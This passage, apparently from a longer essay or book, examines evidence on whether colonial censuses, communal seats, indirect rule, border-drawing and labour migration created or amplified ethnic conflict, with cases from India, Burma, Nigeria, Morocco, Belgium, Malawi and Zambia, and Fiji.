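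They did, on all three measures of violence in the study. Converted into odds ratios, the estimates are about 7 to 9 for violent ethnic conflict in the early 1990s, 3 to 4 for communal violence in a given decade, and 2 to 3 for the start of an ethnic armed conflict in a given year. The highest estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from just under 2 to about 44. *World Politics* published a corrigendum to *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict* online in November 2017, so the exact figures are worth checking against it before reuse.

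A government may ask about groups because they are already quarrelling, which creates a serious selection problem. Lieberman and Singh call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. They adjusted for several measures of ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity, and for how much of the population was shut out of power, and the association remained. They also point out that nearly every African country had several ethnic groups in the late nineteenth century, yet researchers now find some with no politically relevant groups. Diversity therefore doesn't determine which differences become political. The census may influence this, but so may parties, wars and presidents.

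A tougher test compares each country with itself over time. Lieberman and Singh ran this test on the number of politically relevant groups, not on violence. They found a positive association after excluding China, Russia and the Soviet Union, which have far more such groups than any other country. With those countries included, the estimate was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Excluding extreme cases is reasonable, but the result is less convincing because it depends on that choice.

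Most of the governments in this comparison were also independent states counting their own citizens. *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare* addresses outside powers more directly, because it measures how many kinds of communal category colonial censuses used. In its main models, colonies with more kinds of category had lower odds of ethnic civil war after independence, with odds ratios between 0.65 and 0.88, but none of these differed significantly from 1. One margin of error runs from 0.49 to 1.58, so the study cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. It also covers only civil war, and a census might affect riots or voting without leading to one.

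The two studies may both be right. In a third, *Hear nothing, see nothing, say nothing*, Strand and Urdal (2014) asked whether governments could reduce the risk of armed conflict by withholding data on the size of groups. They argue that changes in groups' relative size are dangerous where elections matter but institutions are weak, and only if people learn of the changes. They found that publishing the data went with a lower risk of conflict in countries with stable institutions and a higher risk in countries with unstable ones. An average across both kinds of country could easily be near zero. Stable countries may also publish such data because they expect no trouble, so the lower risk there need not be an effect of publication.

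Myanmar's 2014 census fits the pattern for unstable institutions. The UN gave technical advice, and foreign governments supplied much of the money to obtain population statistics. International Crisis Group's *Counting the Costs* (2014) judged that the organizers had been largely blind to the political risks and that the census had inflamed ethnic and religious tensions during a peace process. Officials used a list of 135 groups from the 1980s. According to International Crisis Group, the list split the small Chin population into 53 categories, many of them names of villages or clans, and put the Palaung, Lahu and Intha under the Shan, to whom they are not related. Ethnic parties and armed organizations objected, and some demanded a postponement and a new classification. Several of the armed organizations had been fighting the state for decades, so the census could have amplified the conflict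 but not created it.

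## Giving some groups seats, posts and powers that others lack

Colonial governments often gave seats in a legislature, jobs in the army and control of local courts to some communities and not to others. These gave people much more to fight over than a census did. Critics of divide and rule usually have this kind of favouritism in mind.

### How favouritism could divide a society

*The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare* sets out the usual argument. When a foreign ruler favours one community, the others resent it and see its members as stooges. The favoured community comes to expect its advantages and organizes to defend them. Once people organize by community, politicians find it easier to win followers by community than by class or region. The danger of conflict should be greatest at independence, because the ruler who guaranteed the arrangement leaves and the communities have to settle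 who will control the state.

Separate electorates, in which only members of a community vote for its representatives, give candidates a further incentive to appeal only to their own community. Suppose a district has 60 Hindu and 40 Muslim voters. If everyone votes together and two candidates stand, a Muslim candidate needs 51 votes, including at least 11 from Hindus. If the 40 Muslims elect their own member, 21 Muslim votes are enough. The candidate then gains nothing by appealing to Hindus, and a rival may call any such appeal a betrayal. Reserved seats need not have this effect, because if only Muslims may stand but all 100 people vote, the winner still needs Hindu support.

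Guaranteed seats could also ease tensions, since they give a minority less to fear from majority rule. We cannot tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

### Four policies in 50 former colonies

*The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare* compares the 50 British and French colonies that had more than a million people and became independent after 1945. The data cover 2,617 country-years (one country in one year) between 1946 and 2010, during which 63 ethnic civil wars began.

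The study defines communalizing colonial policies as those that officially recognize separate communities among the colonized. It sorts them into four types and measures one policy of each type. A colony counts as having had communal seats if it ever gave some indigenous communities reserved seats, separate electorates or their own assemblies. The study measures indirect rule, meaning government through local chiefs or princes who keep real powers, by the share of court cases they heard. The other two measures are whether primary schools taught in several local languages and how many kinds of communal category the census used.

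| Policy | Type | Odds ratios for the start of an ethnic civil war (three models) |
|---|---|---|
| Communal seats | Favours some communities over others | 2.8, 4.6, 4.3 |
| Indirect rule | Gives communities power | 0.76, 0.54, 0.40 |
| Schooling in several languages | Accommodates their cultures | 1.0, 1.8, 1.7 |
| Census categories | Records their differences | 0.88, 0.76, 0.65 |

The first model adjusts for earlier wars, time since independence and conditions that colonial rule did not create, such as mountains and the history of precolonial states. The second adds income, ethnic diversity and current population, and the third adds which empire ruled the country. The ratio for communal seats is significantly above 1 in all three models. The ratio for indirect rule, which refers to a rise of about 30 percentage points in the chiefs' share of cases, is significantly below 1 in the second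 and third. The results for schooling and census categories are not significant in any model.

The study's text describes the odds of war as 280 to 460 percent greater in places with communal seats. This misreads the odds ratios, since a ratio of 2.8 means the odds are 180 percent greater.

The association with communal seats is strongest at independence. When the study allows it to change over time, the odds ratio t years after independence is roughly

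17.5 × 0.95ᵗ

The estimate falls from 17.5 at independence to about 10 after ten years and just under 4 after thirty. This pattern fits the idea that a ruler's departure starts a contest for the state. But the margin of error at independence runs from about 5 to 64, so the 17.5 is very imprecise.

The other estimates also call for caution. Only about 18 of the 50 countries had communal seats, and the wars are unevenly spread, with one country having had ten by 2010. Colonies with communal seats also often taught in several languages, which makes the effects of the two policies hard to separate. An earlier draft of *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare* reports lower odds ratios, 2.2 to 3.2, for communal seats tested without the other policies.

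The measure also does not record when the seats existed. In Sri Lanka, Britain abolished communal electorates in 1931, half a century before the civil war between the government and Tamil separatists, yet the country counts the same as one that kept them until independence. According to *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare*, the dispute over whether to have such seats encouraged ethnic parties and Sinhalese nationalism. If so, the seats could do harm even after they were abolished.

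Indirect rule may have reduced the risk of ethnic war only where it treated communities alike. The earlier draft compared British colonies where chiefs had similar powers with those where only some communities had chiefs with real powers, or only some chiefs had seats in the legislature. The odds of ethnic war were between 2.3 and 9.5 times as high under the unequal arrangements. The lower estimates, from models that adjust for precolonial conditions, are not statistically significant.

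### Did officials favour groups that were already afraid?

The selection problem is serious here, because minorities often asked for special seats out of fear of the majority. In a made-up example, if unrecorded hostility made war five times as likely, and existed in 80% of the colonies with communal seats but only 20% of the others, the average risk would be 4.2 times that of a calm colony with seats (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) and 1.8 times without them (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1). Colonies with seats would then have about 2.3 times the risk of those without, even though the seats had no effect. With a 90% and 10% split, they would have about 3.3 times the risk. Hidden hostility could produce the lower estimates fairly easily, but it would have to be extreme to produce the higher ones by itself.

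A follow-up study, *Community-based legislative representation and postcolonial ethnic civil warfare* (2023), recorded, for nearly all of these former colonies, which ethnic groups had received seats. The increase in the risk of war was about the same for groups that had received seats and groups that had not. This is evidence against the simplest version of the selection problem, in which officials gave seats to the groups most likely to rebel, but officials may still have used communal seats in countries that were tense throughout.

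The follow-up also tested a step in the argument about favouritism, that groups with special seats under colonial rule would be especially angry and likely to fight if they later lost their place in government. The data did not support this. Communal seats may do more harm by organizing a whole country's politics around community than by creating a privileged group that later loses its privileges.

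 Communal seats probably did raise the risk of ethnic war, but by less than the published ratios suggest.

### British and French rule compared

Earlier researchers mostly compared the British and French empires as wholes, assuming that Britain recognized separate communities and France did not. *Colonial Style and Post-Colonial Ethnic Conflict in Africa* (Blanton, Athow and Mason, 2001) found more ethnic conflict in former British colonies than in former French ones. It argued that British indirect rule left ethnic groups competing with none clearly dominant, while French rule left a central bureaucracy that made it hard for ethnic groups to organize. This account attributes conflict to rough equality between groups, unlike the argument about favouritism, which attributes it to inequality.

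*The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare* finds no overall difference between the British and French empires, with odds ratios of 0.8 and 1.0 for British rule. But at independence the odds of ethnic war were about 3.4 times as high in former British colonies. The ratio then fell by nearly 5% a year, reaching 1 after about 26 years. Researchers could therefore blame Britain if their data ended in the 1980s, or France if their data began in the 1990s. France also kept interfering in its former colonies, which may have held back wars there until the 1990s.

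The average also combines British colonies that had communal seats with those that didn't. In the earlier draft, former British colonies without communal seats had about a 0.2% chance of a new ethnic war each year, compared with 1.1% to 1.6% for French colonies without them. British colonies with communal seats had a much higher risk, which cancelled out the difference. British rule is therefore a poor measure of favouritism.

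*Who Inherits the State?* (Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman, 2016) uses the contrast between the British and French empires to test whether including an ethnic group in government prevents war. Governments may exclude the groups they expect to rebel, so simply comparing included and excluded groups could confuse the effect of exclusion with the reason for it. *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace* (Wucherpfennig and Cederman, 2022) explains that Britain tended to keep traditional leaders in place, and these leaders could bargain for a share of power at independence. France tended to replace them with officials of its own choosing. Groups far from the coast therefore had a better chance of entering government in a British colony than in a French one, for reasons that had little to do with their readiness to fight.

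Wucherpfennig and colleagues used only this difference in access to power and found that inclusion reduced conflict by more than simple comparisons had suggested. In 2020 the political scientist Richard McAlexander objected that the pattern was reversed within the British Empire, where more indirect rule did not go with more inclusion of remote groups. Wucherpfennig and Cederman replied that McAlexander had only a colony-wide average of indirect rule, so he could not tell which groups had kept their chiefs. In their new test of 111 African groups, those with a precolonial state were more likely to enter government if Britain had ruled them, and inclusion again reduced conflict. They call that result preliminary because the sample is small.

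The two lines of research are reasonably consistent. War may be less likely when a colonial government shares power among many communities, and more likely when it gives special power to a few. Both approaches recognize communities, so recognition alone probably doesn't raise the risk of war.

### Separate electorates in India

In October 1906 the Aga Khan led 35 Muslim notables to Simla, the summer capital of British India, to meet the viceroy, Lord Minto. They expected Britain to let Indians elect more members of the legislative councils, and they asked for Muslim members elected only by Muslims. They also wanted more seats than their share of the population would give them, to reflect their political importance. Minto answered warmly. In December, Muslim politicians founded the Muslim League, which took up the demand.

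Ali, who told the Round Table Conference "We divide and you rule", had earlier called this deputation a "command performance". He had some grounds for saying so, because the English principal of the Muslim college at Aligarh arranged the meeting with Minto's private secretary and advised on what the petitioners should say. But the college's Muslim secretary had written to the principal first, and Muslims had their own reasons for the request, since Hindus outnumbered them by more than three to one and few Muslims had won seats on the existing councils.

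British ministers adopted the plan partly under pressure from the Muslim League. John Morley, the minister responsible for India, at first preferred mixed bodies of electors that would choose a fixed number of Muslims, but he gave way after the League protested. The rules of July 1909 reserved six seats for Muslims on the Imperial Legislative Council and allowed for two more by nomination, according to the Express Tribune's *How the Muslim League won separate electorates from the British*. By then Morley and Minto were both tired of Muslim demands.

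*Muslims acquire a constitutional identity and enter all-India politics* (2009) traces the separate electorates to Minto's predecessor, Lord Curzon. Curzon had hoped to end Indian political activity, but his partition of Bengal in 1905 provoked a mass protest and sharpened the rivalry between Hindu and Muslim politicians. On this account, Muslims gained a separate constitutional status because a British policy failed, which is hard to reconcile with a long-standing plan to divide them from Hindus.

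Conflict did not follow at once. In the Lucknow Pact of 1916, the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, accepted separate electorates and agreed with the Muslim League on a joint programme for self-government. Hindus and Muslims campaigned together against British rule for several years after the First World War. Riots became more common in the 1920s, after that alliance collapsed. Britain meanwhile gave separate electorates to Sikhs in Punjab and later to other minorities.

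Separate electorates also did not guarantee support for a separate country. In the provincial elections of 1937, the League won fewer than a quarter of the Muslim seats. In 1946, under the same electoral system, it won more than four-fifths. Between those elections, Congress governed most provinces without the League, and the League adopted the demand for separate Muslim states. These events, and the League's organizing during the Second World War, explain the change better than the electoral system does.

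Separate electorates still affected what the League could do with its support. Because only Muslims voted for Muslim seats, the League could cite the 1946 result to present itself as the representative of India's Muslims, though most adults could not vote. In mixed constituencies, the same voters would have chosen among candidates who also needed Hindu votes, and nobody could have treated the result as a Muslim vote on partition.

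Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of separate electorates on violence. The closest comparison is with the princely states, where Indian rulers kept control of internal affairs and about a quarter of the population lived. The Berkley Center's *British Rule and Hindu-Muslim Riots in India* describes comparisons between neighbouring territories, such as princely Jaipur and British-ruled Ajmer. Former princely states now have more religious riots than former British provinces. This is evidence that British rule as a whole did not leave a large and lasting increase in rioting, but it cannot separate the effect of the electorates from that of everything else the British did. The same article still blames Britain for the electorates, among other policies.

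Local ties also mattered under British rule. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) found that towns that had been medieval trading ports were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950, even though their populations were more mixed. Muslims there had advantages in shipping across the Indian Ocean, so Hindus and Muslims offered each other services that neither could easily replace. They also developed institutions for sharing the gains, and these habits lasted for two centuries after the trade ended.

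Verghese and Foa found that the division between Hindus and Muslims had already led to conflict before British rule, so the electorates did not create it. They probably amplified it and helped to activate it where religion had counted for little in politics. But these effects depended on Muslim politicians who wanted the electorates and on the choices that both parties made for nearly forty years afterwards.

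### Karen soldiers and Karen seats in Burma

The Karens are several peoples who speak related languages and live in the Irrawaddy delta and the eastern hills of Burma (now Myanmar). American Baptist missionaries devised a script for Karen in the 1830s. In 1881 educated Christians founded an association that claimed to speak for all Karens, most of whom were not Christian. As with the Luyia of Kenya, local leaders built a larger group out of smaller ones, here with missionaries' help.

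Britain conquered Burma in three wars between 1824 and 1885, and Karens helped put down the Burman resistance that followed. The colonial army recruited heavily among Karens and other minorities. By 1939 it had about three times as many Karen as Burman soldiers, although most of the population was Burman. Karens received their own seats in the legislature in the 1920s, and the constitution of 1935 gave them 12 of the 132 seats in the lower house. Britain ruled several hill peoples through their chiefs but governed the Burman lowlands directly.

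*Communalizing Colonial Policies and Postcolonial Ethnic Warfare* (Lange, Amasyali and Jeong, 2021) combines a case study of Burma with statistics on the whole British Empire. It finds higher odds of ethnic war where Britain had given communities unequal representation in the legislature or the security forces, or had ruled some communities through chiefs and others directly. Burma had all three policies. Census categories and extensive indirect rule had limited or mixed effects.

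The army posts became especially dangerous during the Second World War. In 1942 Burman nationalists fought alongside the invading Japanese, while many Karens stayed loyal to Britain. Nationalist troops massacred Karen villagers in the delta, and Karen guerrillas later fought beside British officers. After independence in 1948, Karen leaders demanded a state of their own. War broke out in January 1949, and Karen soldiers trained by the British joined the rebellion.

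Burma is probably the best case for the argument about favouritism. Burmans resented the Karens as collaborators, Karens feared what Burmans would do once the British left, and many on both sides had weapons. But it is less clear that Burma would have been peaceful without this favouritism. Burman kings had ruled a large state for centuries. Lange, in *Legacies of British Rule*, now stresses the combination of British rule with such precolonial states, because governments that inherit them often build the nation around the dominant community and exclude smaller ones. A Burman government might have tried to dominate the Karens anyway, though British policy made the Karens better organized and armed to resist.

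Similar wars broke out in north-eastern India and south-eastern Bangladesh. *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Warfare* describes how Britain let minorities there govern themselves, while it ruled their larger neighbours more directly. After independence, governments weakened that autonomy and the minorities rebelled. In such cases, the colonial power's successors started the confrontation over autonomy that the colonial power had granted.

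### Cities and religion among the Yoruba

The Yoruba of south-western Nigeria show that a ruler can strengthen one division and leave another politically unimportant. They include roughly equal numbers of Muslims and Christians. They also inherit membership of ancestral cities, such as Oyo, Ife and Ijebu, even if they live elsewhere. In *Hegemony and Culture* (1986), the political scientist David Laitin asked why the ancestral city mattered so much in their politics and religion so little.

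Laitin's test case was a dispute in the late 1970s over whether Nigeria's new constitution should include a federal court of appeal for Islamic law. The dispute divided Muslims from Christians in much of the country, but Yoruba Muslims and Christians did not turn against each other, and Yoruba politicians helped find a compromise. When Yorubas quarrelled among themselves, they more often divided by ancestral city than by religion.

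Laitin attributed this to indirect rule. British officials needed local rulers whom people would obey, and chose the kings of the old cities. Nineteenth-century wars had weakened many of these kings, so officials had to restore some of their authority. For example, they put the powerful city of Ibadan under the king of Oyo and did not release it until 1934. Since taxes, courts and offices ran through the cities, ambitious people organized by city. Officials offered no comparable reward for organizing as Muslims or Christians, and over time the city came to seem the natural basis for politics.

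Yoruba cities had fought one another through much of the nineteenth century, so the British did not create this division, but they kept it alive after the wars ended. It could still turn violent, as it did from the 1980s between the people of Ife and those of neighbouring Modakeke, a town that refugees from Oyo had founded.

Another possible explanation for the religious peace is that many Yoruba families include both Muslims and Christians, so a religious conflict would set relatives against each other. Laitin's evidence cannot fully separate this from the effect of British rule, because there is no comparable case in which officials gave power to imams and bishops instead. But indirect rule also explains why ancestral cities remained so important, which mixed families do not. The case also illustrates how favouring one line of division can crowd out another, an effect that a count of civil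 wars would miss.

### Why the Berber decree failed in Morocco

From 1912, France ruled Morocco through the sultan, who kept his throne but little of his power. Many French officials thought that the Berbers, whose ancestors lived in Morocco before the Arab conquest, were only superficially Muslim and might be drawn towards France if they stayed apart from Arabs. In May 1930 the French had the young sultan sign a decree for the Berber areas. It confirmed that tribal courts could apply customary law instead of Islamic law, and sent serious crimes to French courts.

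Protests began within weeks in the mosques of Salé, Rabat and Fez. Worshippers recited a Muslim prayer for times of calamity and asked God not to separate them from their Berber brothers. Young nationalists presented the decree as an attempt to convert the Berbers to Christianity, and supporters abroad spread the story through the Muslim world. In 1934 France returned criminal cases in the Berber areas to the sultan's jurisdiction. By then the campaign had given Moroccan nationalists a cause, a network and a mass following.

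The French had chosen a real difference of language and custom, but tried to enforce it through religious law, where Arabs and Berbers had most in common. No large Berber movement had asked for the change, so there was nobody with a following to defend it. The sultan was also a symbol both groups shared, and the decree visibly took powers away from him. The decree provoked a backlash, much as happened at Sherif's second camp, where the boys turned on the staff.

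But the protests were strongest in Arabic-speaking cities, so they are better evidence of urban Muslim anger than of Berber opinion. The nationalists went on to define Morocco as Arab and Muslim, and later critics accused Berber activists of reviving the French plan. The decree may therefore have added to a grievance between Arabs and Berbers decades later by discrediting Berber claims, rather than by winning Berbers over to France.

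### Germany's Flemish policy in occupied Belgium

Germany had a more promising division to exploit when it occupied most of Belgium in 1914. Dutch-speaking Flemings were the majority, but French was the language of the upper classes, the officer corps and all the universities. A Flemish movement had campaigned against the dominance of French for decades. The German government hoped that meeting Flemish demands would weaken Belgium and preserve German influence there after the war.

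In October 1916 the occupiers reopened the University of Ghent with teaching in Dutch, which the Flemish movement had long wanted. In March 1917 they divided the country's administration into a Flemish part, run from Brussels, and a Walloon part, run from Namur. They also supported a Council of Flanders, made up of Flemish nationalists called activists, which proclaimed Flemish independence that winter.

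Few Flemings followed the activists. Most leaders of the Flemish movement refused to take favours from an occupier, and the new university attracted only a few dozen students at first. It could hardly make up for the harm the occupiers did to Flemings. German troops had killed thousands of Belgian civilians in 1914, including many in Flemish towns such as Leuven and Aarschot. The month the university opened, the occupiers began deporting both Flemish and Walloon men for forced labour.

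Accepting German favours was also risky, because they would last only as long as the occupation. A Flemish professor at Ghent had to consider that Germany might lose the war, whereas the Muslim politicians who met Minto in 1906 could expect Britain to stay in India for decades. After Germany lost, Belgium closed the Dutch-language university and prosecuted leading activists.

The policy may have had more effect after Germany's defeat. Belgian courts sentenced the activist August Borms to death, then commuted the sentence, and in 1928 Antwerp voters elected him to parliament while he was still in prison. Some Flemings had come to see the punished activists as martyrs. But Flemish soldiers had their own grievances against French-speaking officers, and Belgium had been slow to grant language rights that many moderates also wanted. In 1930 Ghent became a Dutch-speaking university again, and this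 time the Belgian parliament made the decision.

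## Redrawing borders and moving populations

Germany's division of Belgium ended with the occupation, but most colonial borders outlasted the empires that drew them. A border can affect how two groups get on even if neither changes its language, religion or customs. It determines each group's share of the country's population, and therefore which groups can hope to win power.

Suppose two neighbouring peoples have 300,000 and 200,000 members. In a country of one million, they make up 30% and 20% of the population. A politician from either people can build a serious party from its members alone, and can easily rally them by warning against the other people. In a country of ten million, the same two peoples make up 3% and 2%. Neither can achieve much alone, so their politicians do better to present the two as one region and look for more allies.

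### Chewas and Tumbukas

The border that divides the Chewas and the Tumbukas between Zambia and Malawi comes close to testing this idea. The British South Africa Company drew it in 1891 along a line of low hills, for administrative convenience. In 2001 Posner surveyed 180 people for *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* in four villages, one Chewa and one Tumbuka on each side of the border. The two villages of each people were within 15 kilometres of each other, grew the same crops, and were equally far from a paved road and from the nearest village of the other people. Some residents regularly visited friends and relatives in the matching village across the border.

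Villagers in both countries described the same cultural differences between Chewas and Tumbukas but disagreed about whether those differences mattered. The two groups have different languages and dances, and a Tumbuka bride's parents ask for seven cows while a Chewa bride's parents ask for a chicken. In each country, people who mentioned any differences named about 1.7 on average.

| Answer | Zambia | Malawi |
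|---|---|---|
| People here would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group | 21% | 61% |
| I would not vote for one | 24% | 45% |
| I would not marry someone from the other group | 24% | 55% |
| People here frown on such marriages | 6% | 38% |

When Posner's team asked Zambians how the two peoples differed, the most common answer was "We are one" or "We are united".

Chewas make up 28% of Malawi's population and Tumbukas 12%, but only 7% and 4% of Zambia's. Politicians in the two countries campaigned accordingly. Before Malawi's 1994 election, Hastings Banda, who had ruled for 30 years, rallied Chewas partly by warning them about Tumbukas. Chewas overwhelmingly voted for his party and Tumbukas for a party with a Tumbuka leader. In Zambia's 1991 election, President Kenneth Kaunda appealed to both peoples as "Easterners", a bloc of just over 20% of the population. He won only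 16% of the vote in the rest of the country, but 75% in two mainly Chewa districts and 81% in two mainly Tumbuka ones.

Posner could rule out several other explanations. Britain had ruled both countries, and both had the same electoral system. Missionaries had given Tumbukas more schooling than Chewas, which caused resentment in Malawi when Tumbukas got most of the senior government jobs. But the gap among older men was about two years in both countries. The timing of the survey should have made Zambians more hostile than Malawians, since only Zambia was about to hold an election.

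The survey is strong evidence that the country people live in affects how they see the other group, but weaker evidence that group size is the reason, because it compares only two countries and they also had different presidents. Banda was a Chewa who steered investment to Chewas and discriminated against Tumbukas. Posner replies that Kaunda sometimes used ethnic appeals too, so we need to explain why each president chose the groups he did. This is a good reply, though a president's own background surely influences the choice. The 12% figure for Tumbukas in Malawi also includes speakers of Tonga and Nkhonde, so Tumbukas alone make up less than 12%.

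Malawi still looks like a clear case of activation. People on both sides of the border know which group they belong to, but group membership decides how most of them vote only in Malawi. Malawian politicians activated the division, rather than the company that drew the border. They did so long afterwards, because the border had left them with two groups large enough to be worth mobilizing. Nobody surveyed these villages before 1891, so the border may also have calmed an older rivalry in Zambia. Even in Malawi, the hostility had not led to violence by the time of the survey, and in 1999 the two groups' parties backed a joint candidate for president.

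A boundary within a country may even divide a single people. The line between Malawi's Northern and Central Regions cuts through the Lakeshore Tonga, who have their own strong culture. Posner asked 30 Tongas in the north to choose between a presidential candidate from a Tonga town in the Central Region and one from a Tumbuka town in the north. Of these, 46% chose the fellow northerner, and 38% said they would be more comfortable marrying one. Being a "northerner" depends on a boundary that officials drew, so this is closer to creating a division than to activating one. But the sample was very small, and the questions forced people to rank two loyalties that they may not normally have to choose between.

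### Districts and the groups inside them

Internal boundaries can also change which group people belong to. In *Building tribes*, Muller-Crepon (2024) argues that governments tend to favour the largest group in each district. Members of smaller groups then have a reason to adopt the largest group's identity or move away. Over time, ethnic boundaries come to match district boundaries.

This is hard to test because officials may have drawn districts around groups that already lived there. Muller-Crepon therefore studied straight district borders in sub-Saharan Africa, since officials who drew a straight line on a map were probably not following the edge of a group's territory. The population share of a district's main group rises substantially at these borders, whereas it would change gradually if the borders had no effect. The rise is larger where traditional authorities are powerful and where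 the main group is much larger than the others. Data on migration and assimilation indicate that both contribute to the rise.

If so, a district border weakens some divisions and strengthens others. A small group that joins the majority is no longer a separate side in conflicts with it, but people on opposite sides of the border become less alike.

Officials often drew districts around existing groups. *Ethnic Geography and the Colonial Design of Administrative Units in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) argues that colonial governments that used indirect rule tried to preserve ethnic groups by fitting districts to them. District borders tend to follow ethnic boundaries, more closely in former British colonies than in former French ones. The French split more groups between districts but did not make the districts more diverse. When a tribe and a district coincide on a modern map, either could have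 shaped the other, which is why the evidence from straight borders is so useful.

French districts provide a different test because officials drew them with little regard for earlier political units. They broke up Fouta Djallon, a Muslim state in what is now Guinea, and combined the independent villages of the Kissi more or less arbitrarily. Among groups of similar size, which ones became majorities in their districts was therefore nearly a matter of chance. Bluhm, Hodler and Schaudt (2021) found in *Local majorities* that groups that were a majority in most of their districts are better off today, judging by household surveys and by how brightly their homelands are lit at night. Their homelands were more likely to contain a district capital, which attracted trade and investment. This supports Muller-Crepon's premise that being a local minority is a disadvantage, but differences in prosperity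 do not show that groups became hostile to each other.

Evidence on how new borders affect violence comes from Indonesia, where the national government rather than an outside power redrew the districts. Bazzi and Gudgeon's *The Political Boundaries of Ethnic Divisions* found that dividing districts along group lines can reduce conflict, but that the benefit disappears or reverses where the new borders increase polarization. The harm was greatest around elections in which the majority took control of the local government.

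The polarization formula shows how a well-meant division can increase polarization. Suppose a district contains three equally large groups, each at distance Δ from the others, and the government gives one of them its own district. The new district has no polarization, but polarization in the old one rises from 0.22Δ to 0.25Δ, because the two remaining groups now each make up half the district and have no third group to ally with.

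### Peoples split by colonial borders

Colonial borders also left many peoples with relatives in another country. In *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2011) laid modern borders over a map of 834 ethnic homelands from around the time of colonization. For 231 of these groups, at least a tenth of the homeland lay across a border from the rest.

In a later version of the paper, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2013) mapped more than 43,000 incidents of political violence between 1997 and 2010. They compared homelands within the same country, which removes the effect of national differences such as government strength. By their most cautious estimates, civil conflict was about 30% more intense in the homelands of split groups than in other homelands, and violence against civilians was about 40% higher. The results were similar when they compared only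 homelands near a border, so the remoteness of border areas does not explain them.

Rebels from a group split by a border can retreat across it, and their relatives there may supply them or persuade the neighbouring government to help. Some rebels fight to join those relatives in one state. In Senegal, 40% of the battles in the data took place in the Diola homeland, which has only 5% of the population. The Gambia nearly cuts this region off from the rest of Senegal, and the Diola have considerable influence in neighbouring Guinea-Bissau. In Ethiopia, a third of the battles took place in the Ogaden region, where many Somalis live and which has only about 7% of the population.

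In both places, rebels were mainly fighting a government. A border can evidently make war more likely by giving rebels a refuge, without making neighbouring communities dislike each other more. So this kind of violence is poor evidence that the border widened a social division.

The 30% and 40% estimates also depend on the borders having split groups more or less at random. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked whether split groups had differed from others before colonization. They found that only a homeland's land area and water area predicted whether a border would split it, while earlier wars and the slave trade did not.

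In *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) dispute the common belief that Europeans drew Africa's borders in ignorance. They studied treaties and diplomatic histories for all 107 borders between African countries. Existing political frontiers, mostly those of African states, directly affected 62% of the borders. Straight lines were a main feature of only 37%, and most of these were in deserts. The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 dealt only with borders in the Congo region, though many people believe it carved up the continent. Half of Africa's borders took their final form in 1908 or later.

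European governments had selfish reasons to learn where African states ended. They had agreed that a treaty with an African ruler gave a European power a claim to all of that ruler's territory, so its rivals wanted to show that the territory was small. In 1890 Britain and France drew a straight line between what are now Nigeria and Niger. The French later learned that the Sokoto Caliphate, which had signed a treaty with Britain, did not extend that far north, and they got the line moved south. Paine and colleagues also divided the map of Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide. About 7% of the squares that lay wholly inside a precolonial state contained a modern border, compared with 16% of the others.

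Borders therefore tended to leave states whole and split peoples who had no central government, such as the Ewe of Ghana and Togo. If these peoples were more prone to violence for other reasons, the estimates overstate the borders' effect. It is some reassurance that the split peoples had not been linked with earlier wars. But that check uses a map of ethnic groups rather than states, and Paine and colleagues argue that it cannot be used to tell whether states influenced the borders.

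They do not reject every study that treats a border as random. *African Borders*, the African Economic History Network's summary of their work, accepts that chance may have decided who lived on which side of some borders, such as the straight one between Kenya and Tanzania. But some straight lines in the Sahara follow the homelands of different Tuareg subgroups. Researchers therefore have to check the history of each border, including the straight district borders that Muller-Crepon used. Posner's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because he compared Chewas with Chewas and Tumbukas with Tumbukas.

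Between 2005 and 2015, the Afrobarometer survey asked about 99,000 people in 26 African countries whether they felt they belonged more to their ethnic group or to their nation. Members of ethnic groups split by a border were less likely than others to put their ethnic group first. If borders had deepened ethnic division by leaving split groups with a grievance, their members might have been more likely to do so.

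One likely reason is that borders weakened the chiefs and kings who had held these groups together. When the emir of Adamawa, in what is now Nigeria, learned that two-thirds of his subjects lived across a new border, he complained that the Europeans had left him the head without the body. The Mandara kingdom, south of Lake Chad, lost land and tax revenue when a border divided it in 1912–13, and colonial officials on both sides promoted the Mandara's rivals. In the surveys, members of split groups also describe their traditional leaders as weaker.

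This is compatible with more violence in their homelands, because a rebellion needs a refuge and some committed fighters, and most members of the group may want no part in it. Survey respondents had to weigh their ethnic group against their nation, so their answers could reflect either weaker ethnic feeling or stronger national feeling. Either way, it is hard to argue that splitting a people generally makes its members more attached to their ethnic identity.

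### Indian labourers in Fiji

Population transfer is the clearest way for an outside power to create a division, because the power can bring in one of the two groups. Britain annexed Fiji in 1874, and a measles epidemic the next year killed perhaps a quarter of Fijians. The first resident governor, Arthur Gordon, needed sugar plantations to pay for the colony but did not want Fijians to leave their villages to work on them. He had governed Mauritius and Trinidad, where planters used Indian labour, and he arranged for the same in Fiji. Between 1879 and 1916, about 60,000 Indians arrived on five-year contracts, and more than half stayed.

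Fiji had no division between Fijians and Indians before 1879, when Indian labourers began to arrive. The newcomers were not yet one people. They came from different castes and regions, and those from the south often spoke languages that northerners could not understand. On the plantations they lived in the same barracks and did the same work, and a common dialect of Hindi developed. By the 1946 census, Indians slightly outnumbered indigenous Fijians. If we ignore Fiji's smaller minorities, polarization between the two had risen from zero to almost 0.25Δ, the maximum for two groups.

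Colonial policy then kept Fijians and Indians apart. Fijian clans retained more than four-fifths of the land and could not sell it, so Indian farmers had to rent. Most Fijians lived in villages under their chiefs and a separate administration. Indians first elected members of the legislature in 1929, on a separate roll, and those members soon walked out because they wanted a common one. After independence in 1970, each of the main parties drew most of its support from one community.

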